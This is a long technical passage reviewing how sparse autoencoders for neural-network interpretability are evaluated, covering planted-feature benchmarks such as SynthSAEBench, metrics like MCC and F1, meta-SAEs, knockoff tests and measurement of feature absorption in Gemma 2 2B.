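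Firing scores also depend on how often the child feature fires. If it fired on 1% of inputs instead of 5%, the parent latent's F1 would be 0.98, but the child latent's cosine would still be 0.71. Partial absorption may not lower F1 at all, because any activation above zero counts as a hit.

The MCC is an average, so it doesn't show how the error is distributed across latents. An MCC of 0.93 could mean three perfect latents and one composite, as here, or four latents each tilted by 22 degrees. In a dictionary of 4,096 latents, a single composite like latent 1 lowers the MCC by less than 0.0001.

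A plain average also gives a rarely used latent as much weight as a heavily used one. Zhang and Wang found that the ten most frequently firing latents supplied 7.8% of the total activation on an input in the typical autoencoder they examined, and more than 30% in some. Zhang and Wang therefore report scores separately for latents that contribute more or less of the activation. With planted features, publishing every latent's scores would be simpler still.

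### Correlations instead of cosines

Other papers use the name MCC for a score based on activations. According to *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025), Hyvärinen and Morioka proposed the metric in 2016 to measure how well a method recovers source signals. The metric correlates each latent's activation with each feature's strength across inputs, then averages the correlations over the best one-to-one pairing of latents and features.

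On the absorbed dictionary, the parent latent scores 0.87 and the child latent scores 1 under this version, for an average of 0.97. Under the cosine version, the parent latent scored 1 and the child latent scored low. Two papers using different versions could therefore both report a high MCC and miss different faults.

*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) also uses correlations but drops the one-to-one rule. For each known concept, it picks the latent with the strongest correlation on training data, then measures that correlation on test data in which the concepts are unrelated. Two concepts can therefore be matched to the same latent. For example, if two independent concepts are each present half the time, a latent that fires when either is present has a correlation of 0.58 with both. It could be the best match for both concepts, whereas one-to-one matching would assign one of them a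 different latent.

*Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) tested the correlation version on artificial representations constructed without training, so any misleading score came from the metric itself. An especially serious problem for detecting composites is that correlation between features raises the score. A latent that responds equally to two independent features has a correlation of 0.71 with each, but this rises to 0.97 if the features have a correlation of 0.9 with each other. Composites are therefore hardest to detect when features often occur together, which is also when autoencoders tend to merge them. Cosine similarities between directions don't have this problem.

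Both versions also cover only matched pairs, so a representation that kept only one of ten features still had a perfect MCC. An autoencoder with fewer latents than planted features can likewise get a perfect MCC while missing most of those features.

Joshi and colleagues also found that random numbers could score 0.83 when there were half as many latents as samples. With many latents and few samples, some latent will correlate with any feature by chance. They recommend reporting a random representation's score alongside the real representation's score. Cosine scores need a similar baseline because chance similarities are higher when there are few dimensions. Among 256 random directions in 64 dimensions, the one closest to a given planted feature typically has a similarity of about 0.37. The similarities of 0.5 to 0.7 in Plascencia's experiments look weaker against that baseline.

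### One latent or several per feature

A dictionary might represent one feature with several latents, which a one-to-one score counts as a failure. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compared one-to-one matching with matching that allows several latents per feature, using human labels as ground truth. They trained autoencoders with 128 to 4,096 latents on image models' representations of bird photographs and everyday scenes.

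Their single-latent match takes the latent with the highest F1 for each label. Their many-to-one method builds a small group:

1. Pick the latent whose firings best match the images that carry the label.
2. Set aside the images it covers, and pick the latent that best matches the rest.
3. Count the group as firing when any of its latents fires.
4. Stop when another latent no longer improves the group's F1, or when the group has three latents.

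Groups of latents scored higher than single latents in every autoencoder design tested. But scoring groups would hide the fault in the absorbed dictionary. The parent latent alone has an F1 of 0.89 for the parent feature, and the child latent covers exactly the inputs it misses, so the pair scores 1.00. The gap between the two scores is informative, but harmless feature splitting produces the same kind of gap. If one latent fires on words starting with a capital L and another on words starting with a lowercase l, the two together also detect the letter better than either alone.

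Many-to-one matching also treats "or" composites differently from "and" composites. If the experimenter planted "A or B" and the method returned separate latents for A and B, the group would get a perfect score even though the method had missed the composite. The same group would not get a perfect score for "A and B", because it fires whenever either latent does. Klotz and colleagues motivate their method with "striped belly", split into one latent for stripes and one for the belly. That seems to be an "and" composite, which their procedure can't reconstruct.

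They also checked whether well-matched latents tracked the labelled property. They edited images to change one property at a time and recorded whether the matched latents switched on or off as expected. For top-k autoencoders on birds, the matching score rose until the dictionary had 2,048 latents, but the response to edits peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. On everyday scenes, the many-to-one score was almost uncorrelated with the response to edits, and the single-latent score was negatively correlated with it. A latent can match a label because it responds to something that usually appears with the labelled property, such as the background.

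The key in this study lists individual properties and objects but no planted composites, so the study doesn't show which matching scheme is better at identifying composites.

### Looking for merges without a key

A common approach for language models is to have another model describe when a latent fires, then test whether the description predicts when it fires on new text. This test can easily miss a composite that fires rarely. Zhang and Wang give the example of a latent that responds to both Socrates and Los Angeles and fires on about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of 1,000 tokens has a 90% chance of containing no firings, in which case it could neither confirm nor refute any description.

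Other detectors use an autoencoder's structure. A mismatch between encoder and decoder can suggest absorption, and hedging degree can suggest hedging, while attribution methods trace how inputs or latents affect an output. Almost none of these detectors has been tested on composites with known labels. The clustering method of Norrenbrock and colleagues is a partial exception, but its labels can be wrong. The bird and car datasets share colours, so a feature that represented only "red" would be clean but would count as a composite.

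### Meta-SAEs

If a latent's direction is a mixture, it may be possible to decompose it further. Leask and colleagues did this with a meta-SAE, a second autoencoder trained on the decoder directions of the first.

A dictionary might have nine latents, one for each combination of three colours and three shapes. Each latent's direction is the sum of a colour direction and a shape direction, so six meta-latents, two of them active at a time, can reconstruct all nine. The meta-SAE must have fewer than nine meta-latents, because with nine it could copy the combinations, and training for sparsity would favour this just as it did in the original autoencoder.

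Leask and colleagues started with a 49,152-latent autoencoder trained on GPT-2 small. Their meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents, with about four active per direction, and explained 55% of the directions' variance. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, space, Germany, electricity and words starting with E. One for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and, less obviously, Californian cities.

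To check these decompositions, the researchers gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of a small autoencoder trained directly on GPT-2. Together, these results make it unlikely that the decompositions are arbitrary.

Meta-SAE decompositions don't show that the original latents are errors. The network may have a real feature for Einstein whose direction lies close to those for science and Germany. In *HiPACE*'s planted data, for example, the direction for "apple" contains a part shared by all fruit, so a meta-SAE could split a clean "apple" latent in two and make it look composite.

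A meta-SAE could miss a composite latent when no other latent uses the same parts. In the absorbed four-feature dictionary, the child's direction appears in only one latent, mixed with the parent's. A meta-SAE could represent that mixture with a single meta-latent, and the latent would look clean. It would also miss a planted conjunction whose direction is unrelated to the directions for its two conditions.

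Researchers have used meta-SAEs to compare autoencoder designs but have not tested them on planted composites. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, meta-SAEs explained 55% of the variance in the directions of an ordinary batch top-k autoencoder and 42% for a Matryoshka one. The lower figure suggests that the Matryoshka latents share fewer parts, but a dictionary's latents can also share fewer parts because the dictionary has missed some of the network's real structure.

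Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, turned the detector into a training method. Levinson trained both autoencoders together and penalised the main one by

exp(−‖w − ŵ‖² / σ²)

for each latent, where w is its decoder direction, ŵ is the meta-SAE's reconstruction of it, and σ sets how close the two must be to count. The penalty is near 1 when the meta-SAE reconstructs the direction easily and near 0 when it can't.

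On GPT-2 large, this reduced the average co-occurrence between latents by 7.5% but raised reconstruction error by 9.3%. Co-occurrence here is the absolute correlation between two latents' on-off firing. It is a poor guide to merging because absorption also lowers it. In the four-feature model, for example, the correlation between the parent and child latents is 0.40 in the clean dictionary and −0.11 in the absorbed one.

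Levinson also scored how well written descriptions predicted when the latents fired. The average score rose from 0.230 to 0.248, but only 51.6% of matched latents improved. One latent for the word "too" split into one for "too hot" and one for "me too". The original scored 0.73, while the new ones scored 0.68 and 0.17. If the network has a feature for the word "too" itself, the original latent was clean and the split was a mistake. On Gemma 2 9B, a latent for "cookies" split into one for food and one for web tracking, which looks more like a real improvement, though neither case is certain without planted features.

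### Knockoff tests

When a researcher searches thousands of latents for ones related to sentiment, some will look relevant by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) addressed this with knockoffs, a statistical technique.

A knockoff is an artificial copy of a latent. It has the same pattern of correlations with the other latents, but the procedure that generates it never uses the labels. Enkhbayar trained a classifier on the real latents and their knockoffs together, then compared the weights it gave each pair:

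W = |weight of the latent| − |weight of its knockoff|

For an irrelevant latent, W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative values therefore estimates how many strongly positive ones are due to chance. To limit false discoveries to a proportion q, the test selects latents with W of at least t, using the smallest t for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q.

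Enkhbayar took the 512 most active latents from an autoencoder for Pythia-70M and ran the test on 4,096 sentences from film reviews. With q at 10%, the test selected 129 latents. It could select that many only if at most 11 latents had equally strong negative values. The error guarantee assumes that the knockoffs copy the latents' joint distribution, but Enkhbayar generated them from a Gaussian model, which fits poorly when latents are often exactly zero.

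Enkhbayar describes the remaining 75% as noise or spurious correlations, which is a stronger claim than the test supports. A latent for film titles could be clean but unrelated to sentiment. Other latents may have been left out because they duplicated information in a selected one.

This test makes an error when an irrelevant latent passes (a false alarm) or a relevant one fails (a miss). Neither outcome shows whether the latent is clean, since a latent that merged praise with film titles could pass easily. The test might still reveal absorption if the label were a parent feature. In the clean four-feature dictionary, the parent latent already shows whether the parent is present, so the child latent adds nothing and should usually fail. After absorption, the classifier needs both latents, so both should pass. But harmless feature splitting would give the same result. Nobody seems to have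 run this version of the test, and Enkhbayar's experiment had no planted features.

### Comparing a combined input with its parts

If two features have separate latents, an input with both features should activate the latents that each one activates alone. *Beyond a Bag of Features* tests this by comparing three inputs, with feature i alone, feature j alone, and both. If Sᵢ, Sⱼ and Sᵢⱼ are the sets of latents that fire, the expected set for the combined input is the union U = Sᵢ ∪ Sⱼ. The test then computes

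- Recall = |Sᵢⱼ ∩ U| / |U|
- Precision = |Sᵢⱼ ∩ U| / |Sᵢⱼ|
- Jaccard similarity = |Sᵢⱼ ∩ U| / |Sᵢⱼ ∪ U|

Low recall means that latents disappeared when the features came together, and low precision means that new ones appeared.

The test works without ground truth, but it requires inputs that contain each part alone. The table shows the test worked out by hand for four simple dictionaries whose encoders have no biases.

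| Dictionary | A alone | B alone | Both | Jaccard | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Absorbed parent (A) and child (B) | Parent latent | Child latent | Child latent | 0.50 | Error caught |
| Pair latents in the compass example | North-east, south-east | North-east, north-west | North-east | 0.33 | Error caught |
| One hedged latent for parent and child | The latent | The latent | The latent | 1.00 | Error missed |
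| Correctly recovered conjunction | None | None | Conjunction latent | 0 | False alarm |

The method correctly recovered the planted composite in the last row, but the composite gets the worst possible score because the test assumes that features combine by addition. This composite is a conjunction, which is deliberately non-additive.

*Beyond a Bag of Features* ran the test on planted features that fired independently, so the data contained no planted composites and created little training pressure to learn any. With 10 to 100 features in 50 dimensions, all three scores were mostly between 0.8 and 1. Averages in this range don't rule out merging. In the absorbed four-feature dictionary, one of the six pairs has a Jaccard similarity of 0.50 and the others have 1, so the average is 0.92.

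In 1,000 dimensions, scores were poor when the autoencoder had far too few latents and rose sharply as its width approached the number of features. A third version took its planted directions from an autoencoder trained on Gemma 3 270M. In that version, even some very narrow autoencoders scored well, while those with about 200 latents scored worse. According to the paper, a very narrow autoencoder may pass because many inputs activate the same few latents, as in the hedged row of the table.

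For real language models, the paper compared the latents that fire on a noun, such as "shovel", with those that fire on the same noun after one or more adjectives, as in "yellow shovel". Typically 20 to 60% of the original latents stopped firing. Absorption could explain some of this, but Matryoshka SAEs, which should be less prone to it, showed broadly the same pattern. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost latents had been active at an earlier layer, so the network may have finished using that information by then. Top-k autoencoders that always use the same number of latents can't pass this test, because any new latent has to displace an old one.

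## The SynthSAEBench suite of 16,384 planted features

Most of the toy models described so far are small, and nearly every paper built its own, so their results are hard to compare. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso designed SynthSAEBench as a larger, shared test. It consists of a program that generates planted data with adjustable settings, and one fixed version, SynthSAEBench-16k, on which researchers can compare autoencoder designs.

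### Generating an activation

The generator first decides which features fire. For each feature i, it draws a random number gᵢ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The feature fires if

gᵢ > Φ⁻¹(1 − pᵢ).

Here pᵢ is the feature's intended firing rate, and Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into the value below which that proportion of a standard normal distribution falls. For example, a feature with a rate of 5% fires when its number exceeds 1.64. The numbers for different features are correlated, so some features fire together more often than they would by chance, but each feature keeps its intended rate.

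The generator builds each feature's number from 25 shared random factors plus independent noise, so features with similar weights on the factors are correlated. This avoids needing a full table of correlations between the 16,384 features, which would have about 268 million entries. In the standard version, the correlation between two features' numbers is typically only about 0.05, positive or negative.

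The second step applies the hierarchy. Some features form trees, and the generator works down from the root, switching off every child whose parent is not firing. If several siblings are still on, it keeps one at random, much as a dog can be a golden retriever or a poodle but not both. These rules make children fire less often, so the generator raises their initial firing rates to compensate.

Each firing feature then gets a strength

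cᵢ = ReLU(μᵢ + σᵢε),

where ε is random noise and μᵢ and σᵢ set the feature's average strength and variability. The generator multiplies a child's strength by its parent's strength relative to the parent's average. If the parent is 20% stronger than usual, so is the child.

This last rule probably makes absorption easier, because an absorbing child latent writes the two directions in a fixed proportion, which fits much better when their strengths rise and fall together.

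Finally, the generator adds up the directions of the firing features and a fixed offset b:

a = Σ cᵢdᵢ + b.

The directions dᵢ start out random, and a short optimisation pushes them slightly further apart.

### The standard version

| Setting | Value |
| --- | --- |
| Dimensions | 768 |
| Planted features | 16,384 |
| Features in trees | 10,880, in 128 trees |
| Features outside trees | 5,504 |
| Intended firing rates | 40% for the most common feature, 0.05% for the rarest |
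| Average strengths | 5.0 for the most common feature, 4.0 for the rarest |
| Features firing per input (L0) | 34 on average |
| Recommended autoencoder | 4,096 latents, trained on 200 million samples |

Every parent feature has four children, and each tree has four levels, so a tree contains 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 = 85 features. With about 21 features per dimension, a direction's similarity to its closest neighbour averages about 0.15. The activations have an average length of 28, roughly the same as in a layer of Pythia-160M. Training one autoencoder takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single GPU.

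The published rates and formulas imply that a parent almost always fires together with exactly one child, except among the most common roots. This is because the intended rates of four siblings usually add up to more than their parent's rate, which is impossible if only one sibling can fire at a time. A typical input should contain about eight roots, seven features from each lower level and four or five features from outside the trees, which is close to the reported total of 34.

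In the four-feature absorption model, by contrast, the parent fired alone 80% of the time. If all four children in SynthSAEBench absorbed their parent, the parent's latent would almost never fire.

### Five autoencoder designs

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared five designs, which differ mainly in how they decide which latents fire.

- **L1** is the original design, with ReLU and a penalty on total activation.
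- **BatchTopK** is the batch top-k design from the absorption experiments, in which the number of active latents can vary from input to input.
- **JumpReLU** gives each latent its own learned threshold. Activations below the threshold become zero, and those above it stay as they are.
- **Matryoshka** here means BatchTopK with nested sizes of 128, 512, 2,048 and 4,096 latents.
- **Matching Pursuit** has no separate encoder and chooses latents one at a time.

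Matching Pursuit starts with a residual r equal to the whole activation. At each step, it selects the latent whose decoder direction w has the largest product w · r, then subtracts that latent's contribution:

r ← r − (w · r)w.

It repeats this k times, so each choice depends on what the earlier latents left unexplained. The other four designs choose all their latents in a single pass.

For the L1 and JumpReLU designs, a controller adjusted the sparsity penalty during training to reach a chosen L0. This let the researchers compare all five designs at the same L0 values, from 15 to 45, with five training runs per setting.

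### Good reconstruction, poor recovery

The Matryoshka autoencoders recovered the planted features best, with a peak F1 of about 0.88 and an MCC of 0.78, but they reconstructed the activations poorly. Matching Pursuit reconstructed the activations best of the five but had poor F1 and MCC. JumpReLU did slightly worse than BatchTopK on the recovery scores at high L0. The two designs are closely related, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso could not explain the difference.

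An MCC of 0.78 is the cosine similarity of two directions about 39 degrees apart, so even the best design was far from clean on average. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* found MCCs from 0.56 to 0.79 in a later set of 35 autoencoders, which covered the same five designs at seven L0 levels. MCC stayed high as L0 rose, but in most designs F1 fell once L0 passed its best value. The decoder can keep roughly the right directions even when the encoder fires too often.

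The Matryoshka result may depend on how well the design suits the data. The innermost Matryoshka level has 128 latents, the same as the number of planted roots, and nobody knows the equivalent number for a language model. The researchers also added a loss to revive dead Matryoshka latents, which helped most at low L0. They raised JumpReLU's initial threshold too, because the usual settings left about 200 latents dead.

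*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* did not find the same advantage. In its experiment with widely varying firing rates, Matryoshka, BatchTopK and JumpReLU autoencoders recovered only 7 to 9% of the planted features, while plain top-k recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. The planted features fired independently, so they had no hierarchy for the Matryoshka design to capture.

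### Why precision and recall trade off

Raising L0 improved recall in SynthSAEBench but reduced precision, as earlier studies found in language models. For a rough calculation of why, suppose a latent measures how far the activation extends along its feature's direction. The reading is about 4.5 when the feature is present. When it is absent, the other features still produce a random reading, typically about 0.95 in size, because their directions overlap with this one.

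For a feature that fires on 0.5% of inputs, the latent's threshold then has the following effect.

| Threshold | Recall | Precision | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2.85 | 96% | 78% | 0.86 |
| 3.33 | 89% | 95% | 0.92 |
| 3.80 | 77% | 99% | 0.87 |

The feature is absent from 99.5% of inputs, so even a small chance of a false reading on each one produces many false firings. Raising L0 has much the same effect as lowering the threshold, because it lets through weaker readings, including some from inputs where the feature is present.

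### The gap between latents and supervised probes

Kantamneni and colleagues found in language models that classifiers built on latents did worse than linear probes trained on the activations. To check for the same gap, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a linear probe, using logistic regression, for each of the 4,096 most common features. The probes averaged an F1 of 0.974, with a precision of 0.980 and a recall of 0.968. The activations therefore contained enough information to detect these features almost perfectly, but the best autoencoder reached an F1 of only 0.88.

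The comparison favours the probes because they learned from labelled examples and the researchers chose each probe's threshold to maximise its F1, whereas a latent counted as firing whenever its activation was above zero. The probe average also covers all 4,096 features, while the autoencoder average can include one feature several times and miss another.

The gap soon closed. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, one of the benchmark's developers describes asking Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, to improve the scores. F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight and to 0.97 within another day, with occasional human suggestions. MCC rose from 0.78 to 0.84.

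The final design combined five changes to the Matryoshka autoencoder:

| Change | Where the idea came from |
| --- | --- |
| Start with a high k and lower it during training | An option in the developer's code |
| Train the inner levels on their own loss and that of the full autoencoder, but not those of the levels between | An option in the code, suggested by the developer |
| Correct the encoder's first estimate once | Claude, from a 2010 paper |
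| Give slightly more weight to inputs with large errors | Claude, from another paper |
| Order the latents by how often they fire | The developer |

The third change reduces false firings caused by overlapping directions. The encoder makes a first estimate, then encodes the reconstruction error and adds 0.3 times the result to that estimate.

Suppose feature A fires at strength 5, feature B is absent, and their directions have a similarity of 0.3. If the encoder projects the input onto each direction, B's latent initially has a value of 1.5. If both latents fire, the reconstruction wrongly includes B at strength 1.5, so the correction lowers B's value from 1.5 to 1.05, and A's only from 5 to about 4.87. This makes the autoencoder less likely to keep B's latent.

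A commenter on the post reported a higher F1 of 0.989, using a method also found by Claude agents. The method switches off any active latent that contributes too little to the reconstruction. It removed about a third of the active latents, which suggests that false firings had been a large part of the problem.

It is much less clear that these changes help with real language models. The developer suspected that Claude had partly tuned the design to this one synthetic dataset. On language models, a correction weight of 0.3 seemed to break the autoencoder, and smaller weights gave results too noisy to interpret. Properly testing a single change could cost more than $1,000 in computing.

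### Why Matching Pursuit reconstructs so well

To find out why Matching Pursuit reconstructed well but recovered features poorly, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536. Fewer dimensions force the planted directions to overlap more. They kept L0 at 25 and adjusted the amount of training data for the size of each autoencoder.

Matching Pursuit explained more of the variance as overlap between directions increased, but its MCC and F1 fell. The other designs explained less of the variance. The researchers concluded that Matching Pursuit was using accidental overlaps to improve the reconstruction.

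At each step, Matching Pursuit selects the latent that best fits the residual, even though after a few steps the residual consists partly of errors from earlier choices. Among 4,096 random directions, the best match for a random residual removes about 5% of its squared length in 256 dimensions, 1.7% in 768 and 0.9% in 1,536. So even a latent unrelated to the input can reduce the error, more so in fewer dimensions, and these small reductions add up over 25 steps.

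*Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* reports a similar problem, in which correcting the encoder's estimate more than three times improved the reconstruction but made the latents track the planted features less well. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that this kind of overfitting may be why simple encoders have been hard to beat, even though they are theoretically too limited to find the best combination of latents.

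### Changing the correlations and the hierarchy

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also changed other properties of the data one at a time, mostly with L0 at 25. Stronger correlations increased the variance explained by every design except Matryoshka, where dead latents seemed to interfere. F1 fell slightly, and MCC showed no consistent pattern. This fits the hedging experiments, in which blending correlated features improved reconstruction.

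The effects were small, but the test covered only weak correlations. The researchers varied the setting that controls correlation strength from 0 to 0.25, but the generator scales down all the factor weights if the factors would account for more than 99% of any feature's variance. With 16,384 features, this scaling should begin at a setting of about 0.13, so higher settings would all produce the same correlations, typically about 0.08 between two features. By comparison, the correlations were 0.4 in the experiments where too low an L0 blended features.

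For the hierarchy test, the researchers gave each parent two children instead of four and allowed six levels below the root instead of three. Besides deepening the trees, this gave each one 127 features and raised the share of all features in trees from about two thirds to nearly all (16,256 of 16,384). The designs showed the same general pattern as before. The number of roots stayed at 128, so the test doesn't show whether Matryoshka would still do best if its smallest level didn't match that number.

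Making feature strengths more variable raised MCC but lowered F1 in every design. Occasional strong firings make a direction easier to learn, while weak firings are harder to tell from interference.

SynthSAEBench has no separate score for absorption. It measures reconstruction, MCC, uniqueness, precision, recall, F1, L0 and the number of dead latents. Absorption can lower the recall of a parent's latent, but so can a threshold that is too high. The generator records every firing, so researchers could measure absorption directly by counting how often a parent's latent fails to fire when one of the parent's children is present.

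### Is the autoencoder too narrow?

An autoencoder with 4,096 latents can't represent all 16,384 features. Through hedging, it should blend some of the missing features into its latents, so a low score might reflect the chosen width rather than a weakness in the design. A commenter on the Claude post raised this possibility after noticing that MCC stayed well below 1 even when F1 was high.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose the narrow width because they consider it unrealistic to give the autoencoder exactly the right width. They expect a language model to have more features than any autoencoder has latents, and nobody knows the true number. They also argue that the results weaken a common defence of sparse autoencoders, that they fail because of features that aren't really linear directions.

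The later results support the objection for directions but not for firing. An autoencoder with the same 4,096 latents reached an F1 of 0.97, so a narrow autoencoder can still fire at the right times. To find the limit for MCC, the developer trained a decoder with 4,096 latents on the true feature activations, so that every latent fired perfectly. Its MCC was only about 0.87. The original best score was 0.78, and more than half of its shortfall from a perfect score of 1 would remain even with a perfect encoder, at least with the usual reconstruction loss.

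Hedging explains part of this limit. The 4,096 most common features include all 2,688 features on the top three levels of the trees but only 1,408 of the 8,192 on the lowest level. This leaves 1,696 parents whose four children have no latents of their own. If each child fires a quarter of the times its parent fires, the lowest squared error comes from a latent that writes the parent plus about a quarter of each child. This latent's similarity to the parent is 0.89. If all the other latents were clean, the average would still be about 0.96, so something else must also be lowering the limit.

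This makes MCC hard to interpret on its own. A score of 0.84 looks mediocre next to 1, but a perfect encoder achieved at most 0.87 at this width. Publishing that limit alongside the scores would help readers separate mistakes that a better encoder could avoid from those caused by the width.

### Limits and later use

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso intend SynthSAEBench to complement, not replace, tests on language models. Real features may not all be linear, and their correlations and hierarchies are probably more complicated than the planted ones. Nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they overlap, so the benchmark's settings are partly guesses. Real networks may also have important properties that nobody has thought to include.

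The number of features may matter less than it seems. The researchers found that 262,144 directions could fit into 4,096 dimensions with each direction's similarity to its closest neighbour averaging below 0.08. SynthSAEBench has far fewer features but also fewer dimensions, and its overlap is about twice as high.

Later researchers have used planted features to study other questions. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) cites SynthSAEBench but uses its own, much smaller planted dataset. Its autoencoder shares one set of latents among several language models, so that each latent should represent the same concept in every model. The researchers used the dataset to test whether sharing latents would make the autoencoder miss concepts that separate autoencoders could find.

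The test used 512 concepts planted in three synthetic models with 256, 192 and 128 dimensions, and was repeated with five random seeds. Requiring each concept to use the same latent in all three models recovered as many concepts as matching latents separately for each model (a ratio of 1.000). The shared autoencoder also recovered the concepts better than separate autoencoders did, especially in the smallest model.

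This suggests that sharing does no harm when the models contain the same concepts, as they did here by construction. It doesn't show that the latents were clean, because the ratio would also be 1.000 if both ways of matching missed the same concepts.

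## Measuring absorption in language models

Unlike SynthSAEBench, a language model has no record of which features fire. Chanin and colleagues used spelling as a partial substitute, because a program can read the first letter of any token. Spelling also has the nested structure that leads to absorption, since every form of the word "short" starts with S.

### Spelling as a partial answer key

The researchers use tokens that contain only English letters, with or without a leading space. Each prompt gives a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and ends with an unsolved one, such as "dog has the first letter:". Gemma 2 2B does well at this task however long the token is. The researchers then look for the first letter in the model's activations at the word in question, here "dog".

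We know which letter each token starts with, but not which features the model uses to represent that letter. A detector for initial S should fire on "short", but the model might have no single feature for initial S, or it might have separate features for capital and lowercase S. The researchers therefore train a linear probe for each letter, using logistic regression on 80% of the tokens and testing on the rest. The probe's weights give a direction that takes the place of a planted one. As with the coloured shapes, a successful probe shows that the information is present, but doesn't show that the network has a feature for it.

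An editing experiment suggests that the model uses latents near these directions. Chanin and colleagues switched off the latent for a word's true first letter and turned on the latent for another letter at its usual strength. In layers 7 to 9, the best autoencoders could shift the model's answer substantially towards the new letter, although the answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others.

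The autoencoders came from Gemma Scope, a public collection from Google DeepMind, and had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents each. The best latents in every autoencoder were worse than the probes at detecting first letters. Their F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, but for rare letters such as Z it was highest at the lowest L0. Poor recall alone doesn't show absorption, so the researchers needed a more specific test.

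### From missed tokens to an absorption rate

The metric first has to allow for harmless splitting, where several latents share a letter between them. The researchers detect splits with k-sparse probes. They train an L1-penalized classifier on all the latents, keep the k latents with the largest weights, and train a new classifier on those alone. They repeat this with larger values of k, starting with k = 1. If an extra latent raises F1 by more than 0.03, they count it as part of a split and add it to the letter's main latents. In one autoencoder with separate latents for capital and lowercase L, the second latent raised F1 by about 0.08, and each later one by less than 0.01.

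The rest of the procedure runs as follows:

1. Collect the tokens that the probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent. If a letter has more than 200 of these, take a random 200.
2. For each missed token, estimate how much each active latent contributes to the model's answer.
3. Count the token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe direction, and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the next one.
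4. Divide the number of absorbed tokens by the number of tokens with that letter that the probe classifies correctly.

The effect in step 2 is how much setting a latent's activation to zero changes a metric: the model's raw score for the correct letter minus its average raw score for the other 25. Testing every latent this way would be slow, so the researchers approximate the effect with integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the actual activations. They also add back the autoencoder's reconstruction error so that inserting the autoencoder doesn't change the model's answer.

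Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting examples. They expect similar results with thresholds of 0.01 to 0.05 for the F1 jump, 0 to 0.05 for the cosine, and 0.5 to 3.0 for the effect gap. Using the highest score among the wrong letters instead of their average made little difference in the first four layers.

However, the splitting rule can hide absorption. In the four-feature toy model, adding the child latent to the parent latent raises F1 from 0.89 to 1.00. This increase of 0.11 exceeds the 0.03 threshold, so the metric would count the child latent as a harmless split, count no missed inputs and give an absorption rate of zero. If everything else is perfect, this happens whenever one latent absorbs more than about 6% of the parent's cases. The problem is smaller for spelling, because the forms of a single word make up a tiny share of the tokens that begin with a given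 letter.

### The "short" case

The clearest example comes from layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, in an autoencoder with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. Latent 6510 looks like a detector for initial S, with an F1 of 0.81. It fires on most words that begin with S but not on "short", although the probe detects the S and the model can name it. Latent 1085 fires instead, and it responds to variants of the word such as "short" and "SHORT".

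Latent 1085 points only slightly in the S direction: its cosine similarity with the probe is 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fires about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on the words that activate it, so it adds roughly the same amount of the S direction.

Setting latent 1085 to zero reduced the model's preference for S far more than removing any other latent. To check that the S component was responsible, the researchers removed it from the latent's decoder direction d, using the probe direction p at length one:

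d′ = d − (d · p)p

They then repeated the ablation with what was left of the latent, and the large effect disappeared. The part of latent 1085 along the S direction was therefore what mattered for the answer.

This fault would have been hard to detect by scoring directions. If the clean direction for "short" were perpendicular to the probe, latent 1085 would still have a cosine similarity of 0.99 with that direction. In the four-feature model, full absorption reduced the corresponding similarity to 0.71. A small error in direction can have a large effect when the latent fires strongly.

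The ablation doesn't show whether the autoencoder created the composite. The word "short" always starts with S, so the model might store its first letter as part of a single feature for the word. The planted version of this example had the same identifiability problem. In either case, latent 6510 is an unreliable detector for initial S, because it misses "short" even though the model uses that word's first letter.

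### Width, sparsity and depth

Chanin and colleagues found some absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including several hundred from Gemma Scope and some they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The Llama autoencoders included both L1 and top-k designs. Absorption was more common in wider autoencoders and in those with a lower L0. It varied widely between letters but showed no obvious pattern across layers. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) found the same trends with width and sparsity in its own ReLU and top-k autoencoders.

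These trends fit the toy models. A wider autoencoder has more latents for individual words, each of which can absorb a letter, and a lower L0 increases the benefit of activating one fewer latent.

The original metric covers Gemma 2 2B only up to layer 17. At around layer 18, the model's attention moves information about the first letter from the word's position to the final position in the prompt, where the model gives its answer. In later layers, removing a latent at the word's position has almost no effect on the answer, whether or not the latent has absorbed the letter. Absorption probably continues in those layers, but this test can't detect it.

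### SAEBench

A metric that works in only some layers is hard to use as a general benchmark. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) adapted the absorption metric for *SAEBench*, a suite of eight evaluations that they ran on more than 200 autoencoders. The autoencoders covered seven designs, widths from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, and L0 values from 20 to 1,000. Most of the results come from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with others from Pythia-160M.

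| Evaluation | What it tests |
| --- | --- |
| Loss recovered | How well the model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces its activations |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a written description predicts when a latent fires |
| Sparse probing | Whether one or a few latents can detect a labelled concept, such as a profession |
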